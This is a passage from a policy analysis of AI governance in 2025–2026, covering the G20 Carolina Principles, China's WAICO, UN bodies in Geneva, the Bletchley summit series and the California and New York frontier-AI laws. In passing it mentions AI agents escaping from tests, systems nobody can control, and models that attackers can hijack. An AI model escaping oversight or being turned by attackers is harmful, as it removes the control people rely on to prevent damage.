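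The Action Plan said that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome rules or had let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He repeated the point in February 2026 in New Delhi, at the fourth of the summits that began at Bletchley. The United States had refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit but signed the voluntary one in New Delhi, so it seems to object much more to international institutions than to statements.

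### The meeting in Chapel Hill

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025. The first of its three themes for the year was prosperity through "limiting regulatory burdens", according to *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (U.S. Department of State, 2025). *The U.S. G20 Presidency* (Sidiropoulos) called the agenda narrow. By July, sources were saying that Washington had hollowed it out (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*).

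Technology remained on the G20 agenda, and ministers met to discuss it in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). This wording could cover a national regulator as well as a global one. Canada said its delegation would argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety".

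The United States wanted to stop others from creating bodies that could write AI rules. It also had definite preferences about how governments should regulate, set out in the Carolina Principles, a document Kratsios brought. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, was therefore only half right to call the American argument procedural on the grounds that Washington was not proposing rules of its own.

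Most of the technology executives who spoke supported him. Elon Musk said new things should be legal by default and complained that they were generally illegal by default in the EU. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told reporters that governments should regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm. This would rule out most of what AI safety institutes worry about, including engineered pandemics, which governments have to act against before any harm occurs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead asked the ministers to set up safety tests for AI, according to Rozen and Whittington of Reuters.

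### What the ministers agreed

Kratsios told reporters on the first day that China had signed the principles, but didn't give them a copy. The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that every G20 member had endorsed them, including Russia. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes him calling it "a historic moment of unity". The text covers only the G20 ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". This narrower wording is sensible because the administration had said it would not invite South Africa, a G20 member, to meetings during the U.S. presidency of the group.

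G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a non-binding list of 24 aims, and it never mentions artificial intelligence by name. Many of the aims concern research funding, regulatory sandboxes and help for companies bringing inventions to market. The ones that bear most directly on AI rules ask governments to:

- apply the existing rules of each sector to new technologies, where appropriate
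- keep new regulation for novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address
- prefer standards that set a result and let companies choose how to reach it
- count the cost of adopting a technology late or never
- revise rules that no longer fit the technology.

None of the 24 aims concerns new regulatory bodies. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, the document called on members to avoid creating them, but the published wording has no such clause. Ministers instead called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international discussions. American officials can cite this sentence against a global regulator, and European officials can cite it against American pressure to weaken the AI Act, which is itself an exercise of that sovereignty. The sentence doesn't block Britain's Manchester Compact either.

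The clause on novel problems is just as flexible. If no existing regulator covers AI agents that escape from tests, a new law requiring developers to report such escapes would fit the principles. The EU could defend the duties it places on developers of frontier models in the same way.

At the same meeting, the G20 (2026) adopted a longer statement that may be more useful to American exporters. Ministers agreed to look for and address unnecessary barriers to market access, such as needless requirements to keep data inside a country, and affirmed that consumers will decide through free competition which AI models suit them best. But the statement also acknowledges the G20's earlier AI principles and repeatedly uses the word "trustworthy", so the other members evidently got some of what they wanted.

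Jiang Chenghua, a Chinese deputy commerce minister, told the meeting that China wanted a global system of AI governance with broad support and the United Nations as the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). This is close to the opposite of American policy, but Beijing could still back the Chapel Hill texts because they do not prevent it from pursuing these goals.

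Canada didn't change course either. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said afterwards that the government would protect Canadians "on our own terms" and continue with its privacy and online harms bills (Hemmadi, 2026, *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules*). Kratsios had told the meeting that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). The agreement therefore does almost nothing to reduce the differences between countries' rules.

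The G20 text could still have some effect on national rules. Stan points out that governments cite G20 language when they act at home, and a finance ministry that dislikes an AI bill can now quote the aim about the cost of late adoption, which would be a form of regulatory chill. Lutnick got consensus by accepting a text that governments with opposite policies could all sign.

### The American argument and Abiri's reply

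Officials rarely set out their case in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Rules slow innovation.
2. A country that innovates more slowly will lose the race with China.
3. Global bodies entrench the rules of America's rivals.

If all of this is true, the United States should keep its own rules light and oppose new global bodies. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments giving up safety oversight in the belief that speed will make them more secure. He doesn't dispute that AI matters for national security, but he concludes that deregulation does not deliver the security its supporters expect.

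Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. Clear rules reduce uncertainty, while unclear liability can paralyse a company, and he writes that investment flows towards regulated markets. He cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD.

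The administration could answer that AI investors do not behave this way, since the United States attracts far more private AI investment than the more heavily regulated EU. It could add that BYD also had generous subsidies, and that the EU has just postponed its own high-risk rules partly because of the burden on companies. Abiri overstates his case here. But the administration needs to show more than that some rules are expensive, because that argument works much less well against narrow laws, such as a duty to report serious incidents, than against badly drafted or very broad ones.

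Abiri argues that a country that moves more slowly on AI gives up no lasting lead. He writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months because AI is software and spreads quickly. On this view, an advantage that lasts a few months does not justify giving up safety permanently.

The administration has two decent replies. If AI is speeding up AI research, as the directors of Britain's AISI believe, a lead of a few months could grow. And a short technical lead can win customers who stay for years, which is the aim of the export packages. Vivek Chilukuri, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told Reuters that China's progress had made the administration more eager to keep the rest of the world "within the American tech ecosystem".

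However, these replies only count against rules that cause real delay. If the lead is four to seven months, as AISI's comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks suggests, a check that delayed every American release by a month would take up a seventh to a quarter of it. That is a serious loss, but the administration has accepted that a similar delay is possible, since its own scheme for reviewing models can give officials access for up to 30 days before release. The actual delay is probably shorter if officials test while the company finishes its own checks.

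**Do global bodies entrench rivals' rules?** Abiri's account of security implies that a rival's rules are less dangerous than its deregulation. He expects deregulation to give adversaries tools for cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control. Each country's deregulation leaves all of them exposed, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation". This is the same race to the bottom as in the two-country example, except that the countries are competing for national power instead of business.

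An American official could accept all of that and still oppose a global regulator. China might agree to common limits and then ignore them, leaving the United States to follow them alone. A body in which every state has a vote might also adopt standards that suit governments more interested in surveillance than in safety.

The worry about cheating is reasonable, but it is a reason to want inspections. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to on-site inspections of each other's missile facilities without a global organisation to run them, so a direct agreement with Beijing is at least conceivable. The worry about votes is weaker, because rivals can build institutions without the United States, as China has already done with WAICO. Staying out therefore seems a poor way to limit Chinese influence over international rules.

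The American argument gives good reasons to be suspicious of a powerful global regulator and of rules that cause long delays to releases. But it does not show that other countries should do without their own AI regulators, as the official quoted by Reuters seemed to be asking them to.

### Disagreement in Washington

The administration had not settled its own AI policy when it recommended one to the G20. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the Commerce Department and OSTP, the joint hosts at Chapel Hill, were competing for influence over AI policy. Commerce has most of the legal tools, including export controls, which one of its bureaus runs. One unnamed source dismissed OSTP's staff as "thinkers" who lacked such powers.

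Some of the evidence of rivalry is petty. Kratsios ran the first day, with executives on video. Lutnick ran the second, with executives in the room, and said that anyone unwilling to get on a plane needn't bother. Kratsios also raised data centres with Musk despite a plan to avoid the subject before the midterm elections. A White House spokesperson called the whole story "fake news", and most of the claims about rivalry come from unnamed people who may have been promoting their own side.

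Curi reported that American officials were still debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. They also had not agreed on a replacement for Biden's rule on exports of advanced chips and models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the G20 ministers that he opposed a new regulator because a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI. Some American officials were therefore considering a new regulatory body in the same week that their government advised other countries against creating one. A body modelled on FINRA would be national and partly private, which is compatible with opposing a global regulator but harder to reconcile with the broader request to create no new regulatory organisations.

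### Testing at home

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of AISI. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in 2025. Under the Action Plan, according to Just Security, CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluate AI for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", but it addresses much of the same subject matter under headings such as control, robustness and performance.

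CAISI also tests foreign models. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that they were less capable than American ones and easier for attackers to hijack. The results were useful to anyone choosing a model, but they were also good advertising for American companies. Because a testing centre can serve export policy as well as safety policy, other governments have a reason to check its findings about competitors.

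In the summer of 2026, the administration finished a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release. It does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Sam Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. He stressed that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." A developer has good reason to volunteer when the same government can restrict its exports, as it restricted Anthropic's in June. Britain's AISI has no comparable power to enforce its requests.

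The United States can consistently test models at home while opposing international regulation. National tests inform the government and let it decide how to respond, but a global regulator would take over part of that decision and might require the United States to share the results. Those results can be dangerous, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a cyberattack is useful to an attacker. China and Russia would expect to see such reports. The American armed forces and spy agencies also need to know what these systems can do, regardless of the government's position on regulation.

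The arrangement serves other countries badly, though. An escaped agent or a model that helps make a pathogen can cause damage anywhere, but foreign governments cannot read the framework or know what officials looked for. They have to trust that Washington would delay an American product to prevent harm abroad. Advice to rely on existing sector regulators is also easier to follow in a country whose officials can see a model before release than in Brazil, where a health regulator gets it when everyone else does.

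Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thought the two sides were closer than the speeches in Chapel Hill made them seem. She told Axios that Americans often reach similar safeguards through state laws and court cases, and that the EU was preparing its own plan for testing models before deployment. The two sides do address similar subjects, but the EU can fine a developer under published rules, while the American review depends on an unpublished framework that the next official could change.

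### Before the Miami summit

Washington has been willing to discuss AI safety directly with its main rival. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel between their governments on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). This fits the American preference for deals between governments over organisations with a staff and a charter. The channel could matter more than anything agreed in Chapel Hill, since the two countries' companies build nearly all of the most capable models. But the two leaders were still at odds over AI chips and export controls when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

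The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and the US government wants them to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. If they keep the September wording, the G20 will have neither endorsed nor ruled out an international body to check AI developers when Britain takes over the presidency.

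## Shanghai and Geneva as rival seats of AI governance

American officials argued against new AI bodies while China was founding one. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ten days earlier, the United Nations had opened AI governance talks in Geneva for all 193 member states. In June 2027, Geneva will also host the next AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley.

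Shanghai and Geneva are competing to be where governments meet to discuss AI. China created an organisation and chose Shanghai to host it, while Switzerland offers its neutrality and the many UN agencies in Geneva.

### What a host gains

The host of a permanent organisation has a quieter but longer-lasting influence than the host of a summit, who shapes the agenda for a year before handing it on. Much of this influence comes through the secretariat, which usually writes the first drafts of papers, suggests which experts to invite, and runs the courses where officials from other countries learn the subject. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group Article 19 says he expects such routine work to gradually shape what governments accept as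 good practice.

Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that Beijing led the drafting of the UN's rules on self-driving cars after a workshop in Shanghai, and that all the major car-making powers backed the result. Hosting the workshop probably helped China introduce its ideas early, but the rules passed because other governments with car industries found them acceptable.

Hosts also hope for prestige and business. The signing took place on the eve of the World AI Conference, a yearly forum and trade fair. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that the conference drew 432 foreign speakers and official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. The city can't credit WAICO with these visitors, since the conference began in 2018, long before China proposed the organisation. A secretariat's payroll is trivial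 beside a Chinese AI industry worth about $175 billion a year. If WAICO brings China much business, it will be by introducing foreign ministries to Chinese suppliers.

Hosting an international organisation does not give a country control over the rules its members set. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail, has its headquarters in Bern, but Switzerland has one vote like every other member. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave because it thought the union's rates subsidised parcels from China. In 2019 the members agreed to let the United States and other countries that receive a lot of mail set their own rates. The United States won that concession because the other members wanted it to stay.

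### How China founded its own organisation

Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows technical standards in China, traces WAICO back to two of the initiative's principles. The first is that states should respect one another's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and the second is that they should develop AI as a global public good under the UN.

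China then gathered support for these ideas. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI to development and national sovereignty. At that year's World AI Conference, China issued a Shanghai Declaration on AI development, safety and governance, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). China and Zambia also co-chair a group of friendly states at the UN that promotes AI training for developing countries.

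Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster. He presented it with a 13-point action plan but few administrative details. No other government formally announced that it would join until the signing a year later, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

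China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories and records that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the ministry counted 38 founding members.

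The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it, Yicai reported, so it still needed two more.

China bid for the seat of AI governance more effectively than Sunak had. Sunak offered Britain as the home of AI safety regulation but didn't propose an organisation to base there. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) and hosted the signing, and no other city made a serious bid for the seat. But a government that founds its own organisation must find members for it, and WAICO, though guaranteed a seat, began without most of the governments whose rules matter to AI companies. By contrast, the Financial Stability Board, whose secretariat Britain lost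 to Basel in 2009, began with all the large economies as members.

### What the members signed

The agreement gives WAICO four purposes, which Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sets out article by article. WAICO is to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, expand cooperation on fair terms, narrow the gap in access between countries, and deal with AI's risks. Its work covers civilian AI only. Its functions are mostly practical:

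- match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it
- train people and build up members' expertise
- align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- encourage joint research and open-source software
- cooperate with the UN and other international organisations.

A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects its own chair with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution" and can set up further bodies.

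The Council must try to reach consensus. If it fails, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 37 members, at least 25 would have to attend. If only 25 attended and all voted, 17 could pass a proposal and nine could block it, so China would need at least 16 other members to pass a proposal and eight others to block one.

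If WAICO starts with three members, two make a quorum, and Magliveras worries that a single vote could then carry a decision. One vote out of two is not a majority, so this could happen only if the other member abstained. He is right, though, that three members would hardly be enough for a meaningful organisation.

Members will pay annual contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and the Council may take their level of development into account. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, or earn it from joint projects. The Council must approve each gift, and none may distort WAICO's purposes, but this safeguard depends on the Council being willing to refuse money. A host that pays for the building and many of the programmes could gain considerable influence without an extra vote, especially if the other members are poor.

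None of the functions Magliveras lists for WAICO would let its Council order a member to change its laws, fine a developer or inspect a laboratory. Members are to "align and coordinate" their rules, but they can choose how far to do so. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce "legally binding principles and guidelines".

China has also been promoting WAICO with the promise that it will not bind anyone. A state television report carried by Yicai described it as a platform for exchange that would put no unnecessary limits on members' AI development or their cooperation with others. Members can leave on a year's notice. On present evidence WAICO is not a regulator, though it may still write standards that its members choose to adopt.

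### Members and absentees

Of the 37 countries on SESEC's list, 16 are in Asia (it counts Russia there), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Georgia and Serbia. The 37 include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* points out that WAICO includes no major Western democracy. The United States, Britain and the EU's members are all outside it.

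Some absences nearer to China matter more. Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which all have AI safety institutes, did not sign. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates also stayed out, even though they belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies whose biggest member is China. China can therefore say that many developing countries have joined it, but not that it speaks for all of them.

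Xi called WAICO China's answer to the call of the "Global South", or developing countries, in a speech reported by Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres gave him some support, describing WAICO as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). Even if only WAICO's other 36 signatories shared the training, each would get about 28 places a year, which would help a small ministry but not create an AI industry.

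Critics expect China to want something in return. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment before the signing, Basu (2026) predicted that China would build a consensus inside WAICO and then carry it into the UN. He argues that Beijing wants AI governance that strengthens state control, and he warns that a Chinese model might censor discussion of topics such as the right to protest wherever people use it. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so a government with good engineers could retrain them, but WAICO is mainly for countries that have few such engineers.

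Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China proposed. That was fair in May 2026 but out of date by August. Still, signing an agreement that requires so little is weak evidence that Kenya or Brazil shares Beijing's view of free speech.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO is mainly a norm-setting body. She sees it as bringing together activities that China already runs with individual countries, and expects Chinese standards to spread more through the use of Chinese models than through documents. She adds that Washington's sudden policy changes, such as its restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's models, may make China look like the steadier partner. Her reading seems the most convincing so far. It also explains why countries joined before knowing what WAICO would do, since they gave up almost nothing and might get cheap technology.

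Even the commercial benefit to China is uncertain. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that a company cannot charge much for a model whose weights it has published. Chinese developers may win users worldwide and still earn very little from them.

China and its critics share some terms, which can be misleading. Both Beijing and Burnham want AI to remain under human control. But Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) explains that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Negotiators could easily agree on the phrase "human control" and then do different things. A text that named a concrete duty, such as being able to shut a system down, would be harder to misread.

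### Geneva's offer

Switzerland made its bid a month before China did. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) announced on 25 June 2025 that the government intended to hold the summit in Geneva. President Guy Parmelin confirmed the plan in New Delhi in February 2026 and called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The government had already arranged the funding by then.

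The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes it as a chance to combine the country's scientific, economic and diplomatic strengths and help shape the debate. The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, until 2025. CERN strengthens Switzerland's case as a host because it shows that governments will fund a shared scientific institution there for decades. But CERN depended on member states wanting the same machine, and governments do not yet agree on what they want from an AI institution.

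Geneva's other asset is the UN. In the second week of July 2026, Geneva hosted three overlapping events on AI and digital policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) describes them along with the summer's other meetings.

The main new event was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discussed AI's benefits, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights. Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Most of the other groups put safety first, but governments put training and expertise first, a priority that WAICO's founders evidently understood.

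The Dialogue cannot bind anyone. The United States sent an adviser who stressed adoption and economic growth, and the EU warned against a race to the bottom. At the UN the previous September, Kratsios had rejected centralised control of AI, and the United States was alone in objecting, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. China strongly supported a global framework, and it gives up little by doing so while the UN cannot enforce one.

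The General Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every UN region. Yoshua Bengio, who already chaired the scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley, leads it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. In its first report, the panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind.

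The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought these would politicise its evidence. They were probably right, since governments that disagree about regulation can still use the same measurements. But somebody else has to turn the measurements into rules, and the Dialogue has shown little sign of doing so.

Geneva's position as a seat of AI governance is less secure than it looks. The second session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance will be in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third. The mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI lasts three years. Switzerland can offer both a good venue, but the UN's members will decide whether they continue and where they meet.

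### Do hosts change the subject?

The summit series that began at Bletchley is a fair test of how much a host can shape the agenda, because four governments have hosted it in turn. The subject moved from safety at Bletchley and Seoul to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi.

| Summit | Severe risks | Commitments | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | A central subject | Governments would work on risk thresholds; companies would publish safety frameworks | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, without China; 16 companies made separate promises |
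| Paris, February 2025 | Little said about them | Voluntary aims on access, openness and sustainability | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | One concern within a broader programme on AI's uses and benefits | A voluntary declaration | The United States signed, after refusing in Paris |

The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to publish how they would measure severe risks and what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The companies set their own thresholds and nobody could punish them for breaking their promises, but outsiders could see whether they had published anything.

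They were supposed to do so before the Paris summit. The Paris statement mentioned the earlier promises but added nothing comparable. France and India, which co-chaired the meeting, cared more about access to AI, jobs and energy use. Basu recounts that a year later, in New Delhi, the American delegation used the summit to urge other countries to buy American chips and models.

The change of host only partly explains the shift away from safety at Paris. Britain hosted the Seoul summit jointly with South Korea, which helps explain why safety stayed on the agenda after Bletchley. Between Seoul and Paris, American voters also elected a president who disliked AI regulation, and even a French government devoted to safety would have had to deal with Vance. Hosts can probably change a summit's subject quite easily, and American politics made it easier for France.

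The G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, also hosted by France, fits this reading. Tanner and colleagues note that officials had just updated the reporting scheme for AI developers that grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began during its 2023 G7 presidency. The leaders' texts at Évian did not mention the process and gave more attention to protecting children online.

The summit series lost its follow-up after Seoul. Later hosts had no duty to check whether companies had kept promises made to earlier hosts. The series gained a broader membership and gave countries that mostly use other people's AI a chance to discuss their needs. Those are real benefits, but a safety promise from the few developers of frontier AI was worth more than another general declaration from dozens of governments without frontier AI.

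Two parts of the safety agenda lasted because they did not depend on the next host. Bengio's international report kept its secretariat in London. The EU's code of practice, which is backed by law, calls for developers of the most powerful models to have safety frameworks much like those promised in Seoul. So a government that cares about an issue should try to secure a permanent staff or a legal basis for it before its turn as host ends. Burnham will face this problem with the Manchester Compact when Britain's G20 presidency ends.

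The UAE will host the AI summit in 2028 and is co-chairing the one in Geneva, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). Co-chairing gives it a say in the agenda a year before it hosts and may ease the change of host. Its stated aims, which combine safe and ethical AI with growth and training for developing countries, are broad enough to fit almost any summit. Switzerland's two priorities for 2027 are safe use and prosperity, so the focus could move back towards safety or stay as it was in New Delhi.

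### Do the venues get in each other's way?

The venues duplicate one another most in training and access. WAICO, the group China chairs with Zambia at the UN, and a UN network of more than 20 countries all want to help developing countries build expertise. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic, and its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

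Some of this is harmless, because poor countries need far more training than any one of these bodies will provide. But it takes up officials' time. A small country with three people working on AI could have spent most of July 2026 sending them to Geneva and Shanghai, and several of these bodies will also ask it for reports and comments.

The scientific work involves less duplication than one might expect from the number of reports. Bengio's two reports cover many of the same dangers, and participants in a July meeting recorded by Tanner and colleagues thought the reports had helped different forums converge on a common list of risks. The UN panel brings in countries that had little part in the earlier report. A government that would ignore a report with a secretariat in London may accept similar findings from a panel with members from its own region.

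Countries have not had to choose one venue over another. Two large powers are competing for middle-sized countries, which are taking what each offers. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes that Britain coordinates. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement and offered to host its Central Asian office three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI.

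Some participants in the July meeting feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together push governments into two camps. Others called WAICO more of an "optics exercise", which may prove right, since it has yet to begin operating. They were wrong to say it had few African participants, as ten of the 29 original signatories were African.

WAICO's 37 members hold 19% of the votes in the UN General Assembly, too few to block a resolution on their own if every country votes. Stopping one that needs a two-thirds majority would take 65 votes, 28 more than they have. They could still slow down talks that run by consensus, but nothing suggests that Brazil, Vietnam and Serbia plan to vote as a bloc on AI.

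Disagreement between Washington and Beijing is a much bigger obstacle. The July participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the two cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. Hosting talks in Shanghai or Geneva cannot secure that cooperation. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the existing bodies. However, countries could withdraw from that arrangement at any time, and the United States, which has most of the computing power, has said it does not want such coordination.

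The venues could help one another most on testing. The safety institutes' network has published methods for evaluating models, but China is not a member. A Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative in Geneva in July 2026, calling on organisations everywhere to pool their tests. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so WAICO could help by getting its members to demand better tests of the models they download. Guterres asked in Shanghai for testing standards that governments would recognise across borders, according to Caixin Global. Switzerland, which belongs to neither WAICO nor the safety institutes' network, could ask both sides at the June 2027 summit to run their tests on the same open model and compare the results.

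## California and New York: different rules in one market

California and New York passed frontier AI laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026, even though a developer can move from San Francisco to Austin without visas or customs forms and keep all its customers. If easy relocation makes governments weaken their rules, the effect should appear first among the American states, which are the closest available example of regulatory competition over frontier AI.

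### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and it would have required their developers to meet duties before training began, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely and a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

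OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and some opponents warned that developers would leave the state. Eight of California's members of Congress also took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

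Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency and incident reporting. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their advice. The AI Safety Newsletter called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. These developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and report to the state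 every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and does not require a shutdown mechanism. A July 2025 draft would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The signed law does not require these audits.

Developers therefore write most of the rules that bind them. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a model with high cybersecurity risk without the special safeguards the framework called for. OpenAI disputed the accusation. A company that can be fined up to $1 million for breaking a precise promise has some reason to make vaguer ones. The law limits this only a little, by requiring developers to publish and justify any material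 change to a framework within 30 days.

### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had a law. The bill was closer to SB 1047 and would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

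Technology companies lobbied against the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back, as Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then reached a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

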